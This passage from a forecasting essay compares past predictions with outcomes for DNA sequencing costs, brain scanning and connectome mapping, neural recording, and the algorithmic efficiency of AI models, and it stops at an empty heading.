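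These targets assumed that the existing trend would end. The first call reported that most researchers expected the current method's cost to halve only a few more times, with a realistic floor of about $5 million per genome. The Sanger trend would have reached that floor in 2008. For a further hundredfold reduction, the agency looked to methods that copy many fragments at once, which it judged close enough to practical use to reach the market in five years. Like Moore in 1975, the agency examined the sources of progress instead of only extending the trend.

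The next table compares the targets with an extrapolation from the same moment, based on the curve from September 2001 to January 2004.

| Date | Extrapolation | Target | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2009 | $2.2 million | $100,000 | $232,735 |
| January 2014 | $170,000 | $1,000 | $4,008 |

The targets were too optimistic by factors of 2.3 and 4, and the extrapolation was too pessimistic by factors of 9.5 and 42. The targets were clearly more accurate, but they were also partly plans, since the agency paid for research to meet them. Jeffery Schloss, who ran the program, writes in *Genome Technology Development Grants for the Human Genome Project and Beyond* that the program helped fund versions of virtually all the current commercial technologies. As with famous trends, people also tend to remember the successful targets.

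The date each target was met depends on whose accounting we use. NHGRI's cost per genome fell from $108,065 in July 2009 to $70,333 in October 2009, five years after the first grants, and the institute said in 2010 that the program had passed the $100,000 goal the year before. Labiotech dates the $1,000 genome to 2014, when Illumina introduced the HiSeq X Ten, which would be on schedule. But NHGRI's own figure was $5,731 in October 2014. It reached $1,015 in February 2017 and first dropped below $1,000, to $989, in February 2019, which would make the target about five years late.

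Neither date might count under a strict reading of the 2004 call, because it set the target quality as at least that of the mouse genome published in 2002, which scientists had assembled without a reference. The call did accept cheap re-sequencing against a reference as a shorter-term goal, and the curve has measured the cost of this since 2008. Assembling a genome from scratch requires longer readings, and Wetterstrand and LoTempio report that the data for such a genome still cost more than $1,000 at about the time re-sequencing reached that price.

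As with the chip roadmaps, the agency forecast the cost more accurately than the method that would achieve it. Its best-known candidate for the $1,000 genome was the nanopore, a tiny hole that lets a sequencer identify the bases in a strand of DNA as it passes through. Oxford Nanopore Technologies began selling such a sequencer in 2015, but the institute's cost figure fell to $1,000 with improved versions of the copying method meant for the first target.

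### Why did progress slow?

The slowdown was already clear in 2012. The cost per genome rose 12% between April and October of that year, and Grant, in *Price Drop for Sequencing Slows*, reported it as the first increase on record. (The institute's figures do contain an earlier one, of about 0.1%, in 2005.)

One explanation is that a single company came to dominate the market. The centers used machines from three suppliers in 2008, but Illumina's quickly took over, and in early 2013 the institute stopped collecting figures on the other two. By 2022 Illumina held about 80% of the world market, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *This genome sequencing machine can decode a person's genetic code* (2022). A company with few rivals has less reason to pass on its savings. The institute's cost figures include the supplier's profit, so the curve would flatten if Illumina's costs kept falling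 but its prices did not.

The timing also fits a simpler explanation. The centers could gain only once by switching from separate reactions to shared ones, and they had done so by 2012. Labor, sample preparation and overhead also became a larger share of the total cost as the reading itself got cheaper, and packing more fragments onto a surface doesn't reduce them. The cost curve alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations, which would require data on Illumina's production costs over the decade.

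The sudden fall in 2015 counts against both explanations. Illumina dominated the market at the time, so a dominant company did sometimes cut prices sharply. The fall also came from more parallelism, so that source of progress had not run out in 2012. Both explanations are probably partly right. If a market leader released large improvements when it suited its sales plans, prices would stay flat for long periods and occasionally drop.

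### Prices in 2026

New competitors have since arrived. Omics! Omics!'s *Roche Axelios1 Run Pricing* (2026), a blog post from March, compares what companies were charging or promising for a genome at 30-fold coverage:

| Company | Price per genome |
|---|---|
| Ultima | $80 |
| Element | $100 |
| Complete Genomics | $100 |
| Roche | $150 |
| Illumina | perhaps about $150 |

These prices are not comparable with the institute's curve, because the two kinds of figure count different things. Joining them would show a fall of 28% a year from $525 in May 2022 to $150 in March 2026, or 39% a year to $80, as if rapid progress had returned. Roche's $150 is the $2,400 list price of the supplies for one run, divided by 16 genomes. It does not include the technicians, the building, the institution's overhead or the purchase of the machine, all of which the institute counts. It also applies only if the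 laboratory fills every run and uses each sensor 20 times, and Roche has not said what a sensor costs.

Quality affects the price just as much. Roche's figure is for reading both strands of each DNA fragment, which catches errors. By one calculation that the post cites, reading a single strand on the same machine would cost about $30 per genome. Roche launched the machine in June for research use only and gave no price in its announcement (Roche, 2026).

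It is fairer to compare companies' prices with other companies' prices. Illumina promised a $200 genome in 2022, and its 2026 figure of about $150 implies a fall of only about 8% a year. Labiotech reports that the Chinese company MGI was already claiming less than $100 in 2023, so the cheapest offer has not changed much either. If competition were going to make prices fall as fast as they did in 2008, the effect should have been visible by now, although several of the new machines are too recent for their makers to have begun competing hard on price.

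## The resolution of brain imaging

One proposed route to AI was to copy the human brain. Engineers would scan a brain in enough detail to see its neurons (nerve cells) and the synapses that connect them, then run a working model of it on a computer. Predicting when this could happen required forecasts of scanning as well as computing. Sandberg (2014), *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, assumes that an emulation can't arrive until computers are fast enough, some project can afford them, and a machine can scan at least one human brain. Its simulations gave a significant chance of arrival before 2064, if emulation is possible at all.

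In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) argued that brain emulation had a well-defined goal that extrapolations of current technology might reach, while nobody had a clear measure of how far AI was from success.

Forecasters often summed up progress in scanning as "resolution", but the word covers several quantities that have improved at very different rates. In the table, a voxel is the smallest three-dimensional block that a scan shows as a single value.

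| Quantity | About 2005–2008 | Mid-2020s |
|---|---|---|
| Voxel width in scans of brain activity in living people | 1–3 mm | about 0.5 mm at best |
| Detail of electron microscopy of dead tissue | 5 nanometers or finer | about the same |
| Largest nervous system traced completely | 302 neurons (worm) | about 139,000 neurons (fruit fly) |
| Neurons recorded at once with electrodes | a few hundred | several thousand |
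| Neurons recorded at once with light | a few thousand | about a million |

### Kurzweil's scanning forecast

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, which was far too optimistic about the price of computing, also forecasts progress in scanning. Kurzweil wrote that the resolution by volume of noninvasive scanners, which work from outside the skull, was doubling about every 12 months. He had made the same claim to radiologists in June 2003. According to Ridley, in *Future to bring nanobots, expanded intelligence*, he told them that people would reverse-engineer the brain by 2028, and called this a conservative projection. Linden (2011), in *The Singularity is Far*, gives 2039 as Kurzweil's date for uploading a person's mind to a computer.

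If voxel volume halves every year, voxel width halves every three years. At that rate, from 2005 to 2026 the volume would have shrunk by a factor of about two million and the width by a factor of 128. The best functional scans of 2005 had voxels 1 millimeter wide, so voxels would now be about 8 micrometers wide, roughly half the width of a typical neuron's cell body, and hospitals would be able to see single neurons in living patients.

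*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reports that scans from outside the skull still cannot resolve individual neurons. Research groups with the strongest scanners use voxels about half a millimeter wide. Resolution by volume has therefore improved eightfold in 21 years, which is three doublings instead of the 21 that Kurzweil forecast. His forecast was off by a factor of about 64 in width and 260,000 in volume.

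The trend itself was doubtful from the start. *Resolution of Noninvasive Brain Scanning*, which lists the sources for the book's chart, cites an economic study of CT scanners, the head of a scanner company and a paper from 2000 about an unusually strong magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) machine. CT uses X-rays and MRI uses magnets and radio waves, so the chart seems to combine different kinds of machine. If so, some of the past gain came from switching methods, as in DNA sequencing. The MRI paper's title gives an image size of about 2,000 pixels across, which for a human head means pixels of about 0.1 millimeters. But an image can have fine pixels and thick slices, and a still picture of the brain's anatomy is much easier to sharpen than a film of its activity.

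### Why scans of living people improved slowly

An MRI scanner picks up faint radio signals from the hydrogen in the body's water. The finer the voxels, the less water each one contains:

1. Halving a voxel's width divides its volume by eight.
2. The signal is proportional to the amount of water, so it also falls to an eighth.
3. The noise comes mainly from the rest of the head and from the receiver, so it stays the same.
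4. Repeating the scan N times and adding the results multiplies the signal by N but the random noise only by √N. The ratio of signal to noise therefore improves by √N.
5. Recovering the lost factor of eight takes √N = 8, or 64 scans.

With fixed hardware, scanning time therefore rises with the sixth power of the improvement in width. A hundredfold improvement, from 1 millimeter to 10 micrometers, takes 10^12 times as long, so a five-minute scan would last almost 10 million years.

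Better hardware can replace some of this scanning time. To keep Kurzweil's trend going without longer scans, engineers would have had to double the signal every year. The signal grows roughly in proportion to the magnet's strength, and magnets have improved slowly. The machine on Kurzweil's list had an 8-tesla magnet in 2000. In 2024 French researchers published the first human brain images from an 11.7-tesla scanner. That is about 46% more signal in 24 years, enough to make voxels 12% narrower. Better receivers and faster data collection have helped more, but nothing has come close to a doubling every year.

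For small samples, Sandberg and Bostrom cite MRI microscopy with voxels 3 to 4 micrometers wide, but only over a tiny field of view and with long exposures. Water molecules also drift during the measurement and blur the image unless researchers freeze or chemically fix the tissue, which they can't do to a living person.

Functional MRI, the usual way to image brain activity over time, has another limit that longer scanning can't remove, because it detects changes in blood oxygen rather than the firing of neurons. When neurons in one area become more active, the vessels around them widen and bring in more oxygen than the neurons use, and the signal peaks about five seconds later. The extra oxygenated blood then drains into larger veins, so part of the signal appears downstream of the neurons that caused it. At ordinary magnet strengths, this blurs the image by a few millimeters.

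Suppose the blood response spreads each point of activity over 2 millimeters. If this blur and the blur from the voxels are both roughly bell-shaped, their combined width is the square root of the sum of their squares. A 1-millimeter voxel gives √(2² + 1²), or 2.24 millimeters, and a half-millimeter voxel gives √(2² + 0.5²), or 2.06. The smaller voxel requires 64 times as much scanning and makes the picture 8% sharper. Stronger magnets and methods that ignore the large veins reduce the blur from the blood response, so some laboratories work below a millimeter. But even the smallest vessels supply many neurons, and a cubic millimeter of human cortex contains tens of thousands.

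Kurzweil also expected billions of robots the size of blood cells to enter the brain's capillaries in the 2020s and scan the neurons from close up. Linden, a neuroscientist, objected that brain cells are packed too tightly for a robot 7 micrometers wide to move among them without destroying tissue. The robot would also need a power source and a way to evade the immune cells that attack foreign bodies. Kurzweil had suggested keeping the robots inside the capillaries, which would avoid some of the damage, but they would still need power and a way to see through the surrounding tissue. As of December 2026, nobody has scanned a brain this way.

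### Electron microscopes already saw enough

Sandberg and Bostrom avoided these limits by planning to scan dead brains. Their roadmap grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, where most participants agreed that an emulation would need voxels of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometers. The scan has to follow axons, the fibers that carry a neuron's output, from cell to cell, and the thinnest are about 50 nanometers wide. The roadmap gives both 1.1 × 10^21 and 1.4 × 10^21 as the number of such voxels in a human brain.

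Electron microscopes had long been able to resolve this much detail. Technicians fix the brain chemically, embed it in plastic, stain it with heavy metals and cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick. John White and colleagues used such slices to map the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and published the map in 1986. By 2008 several types of electron microscope could resolve 5 nanometers or less, so Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that the remaining problem was handling much more tissue and data.

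Cutting the tissue was one obstacle. In the traditional method, each slice floats on water until a technician uses an eyelash to scoop it onto a tiny grid, which is impractical for large volumes. A machine developed at Harvard collected the slices on tape instead, but by 2008 the largest piece it had cut was 0.1 cubic millimeters.

Imaging took even longer, because a scanning electron microscope builds up its picture one pixel at a time. Sandberg and Bostrom considered a single circuit in the visual cortex, which would spread over about 10 cubic millimeters, or 8 × 10^15 voxels. At the 100,000 voxels per second then typical of machines that image the face of a block, scanning it would take more than 2,000 years. Slices on tape accept a stronger stain, which allows about a million voxels per second, but the scan would still take more than 200 years. A coarser, light-based machine could image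 an entire mouse brain in about 100 hours, but it could not follow thin axons. Matching the detail of an electron microscope would have required about 36,000 times as many voxels.

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom thought microscopes with 1,000 parallel electron beams were achievable by 2018. A thousand of these microscopes could image a human brain in less than four years if only a tenth of it needed full detail. The multi-beam microscopes that brain researchers could buy over the following decade had 61 or 91 beams. Sandberg and Bostrom had expected the chip industry to drive development because it wanted electron beams for printing circuits, but chip makers chose extreme-ultraviolet light instead.

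### Tracing the neurons

To turn the images into a wiring diagram, or connectome, someone has to follow every fiber through the stack of slices and decide which pieces belong to the same cell. In 2008 people did this largely by hand, at one to two hours per cubic micrometer. At that speed a cubic millimeter would take one to two billion hours, which is at least a year's work for 500,000 people.

Accuracy matters as much as speed. A fiber that runs straight through 1 millimeter of tissue crosses 20,000 slices. If the tracer loses the fiber or joins it to the wrong one only once in 10,000 slices on average, one fiber in seven is traced without a mistake. Longer fibers are more likely to be traced wrongly, which is one reason mammal brains are harder to trace than insect brains.

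Machine learning changed the work from tracing to proofreading. A neural network learns from examples that people have traced, then assigns each voxel to a cell, and people correct its mistakes. The change was large but not immediate. Urai, Doiron and colleagues noted in *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021) that researchers had imaged the whole fly brain by 2018, but nobody had yet finished tracing it. The FlyWire project, an international collaboration, published the complete map of the adult brain in October 2024, after roughly 30 person-years of proofreading.

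| Tissue | Published | Size of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*), whole nervous system | 1986 | 302 neurons |
| Adult fruit fly, whole brain | 2024 | about 139,000 neurons, 50 million synapses |
| Mouse visual cortex, 1 cubic millimeter | 2025 | about 200,000 cells, 523 million synapses |

The mouse map is less complete than the other two. It covers a block of about one five-hundredth of a mouse brain, and many fibers leave the block before reaching the cells they connect to. Software traced the whole block, but people had proofread only a small fraction of its neurons.

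Over the 38 years between the worm and fly connectomes, the number of neurons mapped doubled every 4.3 years on average. At that rate, researchers would finish mapping the mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons, in the early 2060s. This forecast is weak because it uses only two points. For about 30 years the worm was the only animal with a complete connectome, so forecasters had no trend to extrapolate.

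Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron and that recent maps of larval zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. They credit the drop to faster microscopes and AI tracing. The cost fell 165-fold in a little under 40 years, halving about every five years, but this average probably understates the current pace because the machine-learning gains are recent.

At the zebrafish cost of $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost about $7 billion. This is probably an underestimate, since mouse neurons are much larger than a zebrafish larva's and take more proofreading. The cost would have to fall to about $1.40 per neuron to bring the total down to $100 million. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and would cost $8.6 trillion at $100 each, so nobody will scan one without another very large fall in cost.

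Some newer methods could produce such a fall. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve the synapses. Researchers can also give each neuron its own molecular barcode, so that a computer can match two pieces of the same cell without following the fiber between them. Zanichelli and colleagues think this could greatly reduce proofreading. If barcoding works on whole mammalian brains, extrapolating the old cost trend will work as poorly as extrapolating the old sequencing trend did in 2007.

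Data storage is also becoming a problem. One cubic millimeter takes up about 1.6 petabytes at the voxel size used for the mouse, so a whole mouse brain would take up close to an exabyte (1,000 petabytes).

### How many neurons can be recorded at once

A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly or when they fire. Researchers therefore also record living neurons, and there is enough data to track progress in these recordings over time. In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording collected 56 studies from about five decades and found that the number of neurons recorded at once with electrodes had doubled every 7.4 ± 0.4 years. They forecast that physiologists would be able to record about 1,000 neurons at once by 2026.

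Musacchio (2026), in *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, concludes that the forecast has largely held, since recordings of hundreds to thousands of neurons are now routine. The forecast was too cautious, and Urai and colleagues had already judged in 2021 that growth had outrun it. Much of the progress came from Neuropixels probes, thin silicon needles with about 1,000 recording sites in the 2017 version and up to 10,000 in later ones.

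If the current record is about 3,000 neurons, Stevenson and Kording's forecast was too low by a factor of three. That is a small error over 15 years, but the forecast trend was so slow that it equals nearly 12 years of progress. The trend would have reached 3,000 neurons in about 2038.

Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter, but they vary. According to xcorr's blog post *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021), Stevenson had updated the figure to six years. The post also fitted the newer data with a constant growth rate, giving more weight to large recordings and so to recent years, and got 4.5 years. A second fit, which let progress speed up over time, put the current doubling time at 3.6 years, with a 95% interval from 3.5 to 3.7. Stevenson then redid the analysis and got between 4.5 and 5.6 years, depending on the assumptions. Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances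 in Neural Recording*, a running collection of the data, still gives about seven years.

The interval from 3.5 to 3.7 covers only the uncertainty within one model, and the choice of model matters far more. Assuming accelerating progress, xcorr projects recordings of a million neurons by 2045. If the number instead doubled every five years from 3,000 in 2025, it would reach a million in about 2067. The record since 2008 fits the slower pace better. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a rise from a few hundred neurons to several thousand, and a tenfold rise in 17 years is a doubling about every five years.

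The number of neurons recorded with light has grown faster. Researchers add a molecule that glows when calcium enters an active neuron, then film the tissue through a microscope. In 2013 a team recorded about 80% of the roughly 100,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish, which is transparent. By 2021 another team had recorded a million neurons in a mouse, about a tenth of those in its cortex. xcorr estimated that the number doubled in just under two years, and credited the cheap light sensors developed for phones and telecommunications.

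This trend seems to have stalled. Zanichelli and colleagues still report about a million mouse neurons in 2025, when a doubling every two years would have reached four million. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes see mainly the layers near the surface. Researchers also have to trade the number of neurons against speed and image quality, so the count can stay flat while recordings improve in other ways. Calcium changes much more slowly than neurons fire, so these films give only a rough idea of when each neuron was active.

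Kurzweil's 2003 talk was more accurate about new imaging tools than about scanners. He expected tools that could show individual neurons signaling to be working within two or three years. Researchers can now use light to measure voltage in tens of thousands of neurons, up from hundreds, and these measurements can show single firings. But they do this in animals, often through an opening in the skull, and his date for understanding the brain depended on seeing individual neurons signal in people.

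Urai and colleagues estimated that a complete recording of a mouse brain was two decades to more than a century away. Extrapolating the trends gives a similar range. The optical trend would go from a million neurons to the mouse brain's 70 million in about 12 years, while the original electrode trend, starting from 3,000, would take about 107 years.

### The 2008 timetable

Sandberg and Bostrom expected human brain emulation before the middle of this century, if models of neurons' electrical behavior were detailed enough. They expected emulations of simple mammals one to two decades earlier, between about 2030 and 2040. Neither date has passed, but some of the steps toward emulation are late.

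They wrote that a detailed connectome should be possible "in the very near future", in particular the exact wiring of the small columns of cells that make up the cortex. It took 17 years to publish a cubic millimeter. To scan a whole mouse brain by 2040, researchers would have to double the imaged volume about every 20 months from 2025. The volume doubled only every five years between 2008, when the Harvard machine had cut 0.1 cubic millimeters, and 2025, when it reached 1 cubic millimeter. Progress was faster than that, because nobody had imaged and traced the whole 2008 sample, but the required pace is still very fast.

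They also saw no obstacle in 2008 to attempting an emulation of an invertebrate. Researchers have tried, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that models built on the worm's wiring reproduce specific behaviors, and that models of the whole fly brain reproduce the known dynamics of some circuits. Neither kind of model yet behaves like the animal in general. An emulation would also be hard to check, because no method has recorded single firings from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain.

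The timetable came mostly from computing. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated when a project could afford to simulate the brain at each level of detail. For electrical models, their two computing trends gave 2033 and 2068 on a $1 million budget, and about 2022 and 2049 on a $1 billion budget. "Before mid-century" fits the later of the $1 billion dates. Sandberg and Bostrom had no comparable trend for scanning and tracing, so they assumed these would be ready in time.

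Sandberg and Bostrom named computing power and money for large scanning facilities as the most likely obstacles to large simulations. So far the shortage of data has mattered more. Zanichelli and colleagues report simulations approaching the scale of a human brain on large clusters of GPUs, though with greatly simplified neurons. But researchers rarely have data on both the wiring and the activity of the same animal's brain, and they still can't reliably predict a neuron's behavior from its structure. Sandberg and Bostrom had listed whether such prediction is possible as an open question.

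They were more careful about uncertainty than their roadmap's timetable suggests. They sorted the required technologies by who was paying for them, and wrote that those specific to brain emulation would be the hardest to forecast because they had few researchers and weak commercial support. Computers were easier to forecast because a mass market paid for their improvement. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide worked directly on brain emulation.

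## Algorithmic efficiency: how fast it rises and how it was forecast

Forecasters can look up prices or specifications for chips, DNA sequencers and microscopes, but researchers have to infer algorithmic efficiency. They fix a level of performance, find the least computation that reached it at each date, and measure how quickly that amount falls. Their estimates differ much more than estimates of any hardware trend, partly because they hold different things constant.

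### How the measurement works

Suppose that in 2020 it took 1,000 units of computation to train a program to pass some test, and that in 2024 it took 250. The computation halved twice in four years, so the halving time is 24 months. Two formulas convert between a halving time and a yearly factor:

yearly factor = 2^(12 ÷ halving time in months)

halving time in months = 12 × log 2 ÷ log (yearly factor)

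A halving time of 24 months is a gain of 1.4 times a year, and one of 12 months is a gain of 2 times. A gain of 3 times a year means halving every 7.6 months, and 10 times a year means halving every 3.6 months. Short halving times are easy to misread because a small change in them makes a large difference to the yearly gain. Shortening the halving time from 3.6 months to 2 raises the gain from 10 times a year to 64.

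Researchers often have to estimate the gain from better algorithms indirectly, because nobody has trained old and new programs to the same level of performance. They estimate how much extra computation should have improved performance and credit the rest of the improvement to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this method to how economists measure productivity growth, as the growth in output that growth in capital and labor does not explain. Any error in the estimated effect of computation therefore causes an error in the estimate of algorithmic progress. Better training data also counts as algorithmic progress, because it too reduces the computation needed to reach a given level of performance.

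### Six areas of computing in 2013

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) collected long-running performance records from areas of computing. Chess programs had gained about 50 points a year for four decades on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. Go programs had improved by about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year for three decades. The largest number factored had grown by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades. Computing power grew ten-thousand-fold over those two decades, and Grace could not tell how much of the factoring progress came from it.

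Where the data allowed, Grace subtracted the likely effect of faster machines from the total improvement and found that algorithms contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as hardware.

Grace warned that such a sample is probably optimistic, because people tend to write about problems that are improving quickly. Results for SAT solvers, which decide whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, support the warning. In competitions run on fixed hardware from 2007 to 2011, their performance rose by only 5–15% a year, while surveys that picked the test problems afterward found much faster progress. Programs for planning problems such as scheduling doubled in speed every year, one of the fastest gains in the collection, but that field drew attention because of its gains.

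### Images, 2012 to 2019

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown trained open-source versions of well-known image networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They counted the operations each network needed to match AlexNet, which put the right label among its five best guesses 79.1% of the time. EfficientNet, published in 2019, needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had in 2012. The computation required therefore halved every 16 months on average, an efficiency gain of 1.7 times a year. Most of the gain came from faster learning, since EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes through the photographs and each pass took half the computation.

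The factor of 44 depends on small choices. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes, and if training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that controls how strongly a network adjusts itself during training. This often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks by a factor of two to four, with little change in their final accuracy.

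Their other comparisons gave a wide range of rates. The computation needed to match ResNet-50, a better image network, fell at almost the same pace, halving every 17 months. For machine translation it halved every 6 months over three years. For a program that plays the video game Dota it halved every 25 days, though that figure covers two months of work by one team. Hernandez and Brown declined to say whether any of these trends would continue. They thought the 44-fold gain was probably too low for image recognition as a whole, because it is measured from AlexNet, which was itself a large advance on earlier methods.

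A later estimate for ImageNet shows much faster progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites work from 2022 by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who fitted a statistical model and found a halving every 9 months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. Over seven years, that rate gives about a 650-fold gain instead of 44-fold. The interval is wide enough to include both rates.

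### Language models, 2012 to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the statistical method to text. They gathered results for 231 language models on three standard collections of writing. The score is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. They assumed that the loss falls as models and datasets grow:

loss = A ÷ (effective size)^α + B ÷ (effective data)^β

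A model's effective size is its actual size multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the date, and its effective data is defined the same way. The fit estimates how much better a newer model does than an older one of the same size trained on the same amount of text. Training computation is roughly proportional to size times data, so adding the two growth rates gives a growth rate for computation.

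The computation needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency therefore rose by a factor of 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3. Combining the ten best of roughly 90 versions of the equation gave a halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

Even within the narrower interval, the total gain over the nine years from 2014 to 2023 ranges from about 190-fold, with a halving time of 14.3 months, to about 17-million-fold, with a halving time of 4.5 months. Ho and colleagues extrapolated a 22,000-fold gain, but they point out that no comparison in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain. Early researchers did not train models large enough to reveal one that large. Newer models were also usually larger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more computation.

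The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the study's result as a factor of 2 to 6 per year. A later recalculation with updated data, which Epoch AI lists in its February 2026 review of the subject, kept the central estimate of 3 but widened the interval to 1.5–64.

### Whitfill's objection

The equation assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that algorithm quality differs between laboratories, and that laboratories choose how much data and computation to use partly based on that quality.

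If laboratories with better algorithms use smaller datasets because they are already ahead, models trained on little data will do surprisingly well, and the fit will underestimate the effect of data. Because losses kept falling as datasets grew, the fit will then attribute some of that improvement to time, which the equation counts as better algorithms, and its estimate of algorithmic progress will be too high. If the laboratories with the best algorithms also have the largest datasets, the estimate will be too low. Whitfill simulated both cases with the real dataset sizes and a true rate of 45% a year. With a moderate correlation between algorithm quality and dataset size, the fit gave 93% in the first case and 16.5% in the second.

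Whitfill suspects the estimate is too high. In experiments that keep the algorithm fixed, β is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. The estimated exponential growth rate has β in its denominator, so a β that is nine times too small could make that rate nine times too high. If all of the measured progress were overstated this much, the halving time would be about six years instead of 8.4 months, and efficiency would improve by a factor of only 1.1 a year.

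Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, wrote in Epoch AI's review that the objection was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". But Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first pass, and the two values of β are not really comparable. No model can predict text perfectly, so the loss has a floor, which experimenters subtract before measuring β. Ho and colleagues set the floor to zero in their main equation. If the floor is 2 and the loss is 3, ten times as much data cuts the part above the floor from 1 to 0.43, so the whole loss falls by only 19%. A fit that ignores the floor would then put β at 0.09 instead of 0.37, even if every laboratory used the same algorithms. Ho and colleagues also report that adding a floor does not change their halving time in practice. The low β is therefore weak evidence for an error as large as ninefold. The problem Whitfill describes is still real, but nobody knows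 whether it makes the estimate too high or too low.

### The recent estimates

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tackled a different problem. A benchmark, or standard test, is useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. They linked 38 benchmarks by using models that had taken several of them, which put 179 models on one scale of capability. They then assumed:

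capability = k × ln(training computation) + b

Here k measures how much computation helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since models within a generation share the same training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of about 6 a year (e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168)).

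Much of the uncertainty comes from k, which describes how much computation improves capability. If computation helps less, matching a given gain in capability takes more of it, so the estimate of algorithmic progress is higher. Estimating k from the Llama 2 models alone implies that algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of 4 a year, while the Llama 3.1 models imply a factor of 20. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50.

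Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, studied the cost of using models rather than training them. From April 2024 to November 2025, the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for the most cost-effective models. They then looked only at models that anyone can download and run, since competition keeps profit margins on these low, and divided out the improvement in hardware. After these adjustments, the price fell by a factor of about 3 a year.

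The highest estimate comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also published Grace's report. Scher took estimates of training computation for models released from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score level, Scher drew a line through the models that each reached it with less computation than any earlier model. The median line gives a gain of 16 times a year, and an average weighted by Scher's judgment gives about 60.

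| Source | What it holds fixed | Gain per year | Halving time | Range per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on images | 1.7× | 16 months | none given |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss in predicting text | 2.7× | 8.4 months | 1.8–6.3× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark score, cost of use | 3× | 7.6 months | about 1.5–7× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Capability on linked benchmarks | 6× | 4.6 months | 1–50× |
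| Epoch AI's best guess | Capability, all training included | 10× | 3.6 months | 2–50× |
| MIRI | Index score, catching up | 16–60× | 2–3 months | 2–200× |

Over five years, the slowest rate in the table cuts the computation needed by a factor of 13, and the fastest cuts it by a factor of nearly 800 million.

Three of the published figures agree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online post revised in February 2026, compares Epoch AI's 8 months with the 7½ months implied by *The Price of Progress* and the 6 months implied by a 2025 guess from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the first figure is about training, the second is about use, and the third is a guess.

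### Why the estimates differ

Part of the spread comes from the choice of reference task. In *The Price of Progress*, the price of matching the strongest group of models on a set of graduate-level science questions fell 31-fold a year, while the price of matching the weakest group fell only 1.7-fold. For images, the easier and harder targets gave almost the same rate. Measured gains can also depend on how much computation the models use.

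The difference between catching up and leading probably matters more. Once one developer has reached a capability, others can train a smaller model on the output of the larger one, a method known as distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with 3% of its training computation, a 33-fold reduction that excludes the computation used to train BERT. The first developer to reach a capability has no larger model to copy. Scher's figures describe catching up, so they are useful for predicting how quickly others will match a new system. Forecasting when advanced AI will first arrive requires the rate for leaders, which is harder to observe and may be much lower.

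Benchmarks can exaggerate the gains too. Developers train for the tests that people currently watch, so newer models have an advantage on those tests that they might not have elsewhere. Models that reason at length before answering also score higher by using more computation per answer, and counting only training computation makes that whole improvement look like better training. The loss in predicting text avoids these problems but misses most of the gains from post-training. Those missing gains are one reason Epoch AI's best guess is well above 3.

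Most leading developers also no longer publish how much computation they use, so outsiders estimate it, and an error in the estimate for one model can change a whole trend. At one level of the index, Scher's line starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less estimated computation, so the line implies a gain of about 30,000 times a year. Epoch AI describes a more extreme case, in which GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the computation. At that rate, efficiency would rise about 244 million times (5^12) in a year. Algorithms did not improve that quickly, and xAI more likely used much more computation than it needed.

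Even so, the gains are real. Epoch AI points out that gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025, took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores far higher on a test of general knowledge. Comparing its score with those of larger models of the earlier kind gives a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. Several times a year is a reasonable summary for recent language models, but the evidence does not support anything more precise.

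### Few forecasts to score

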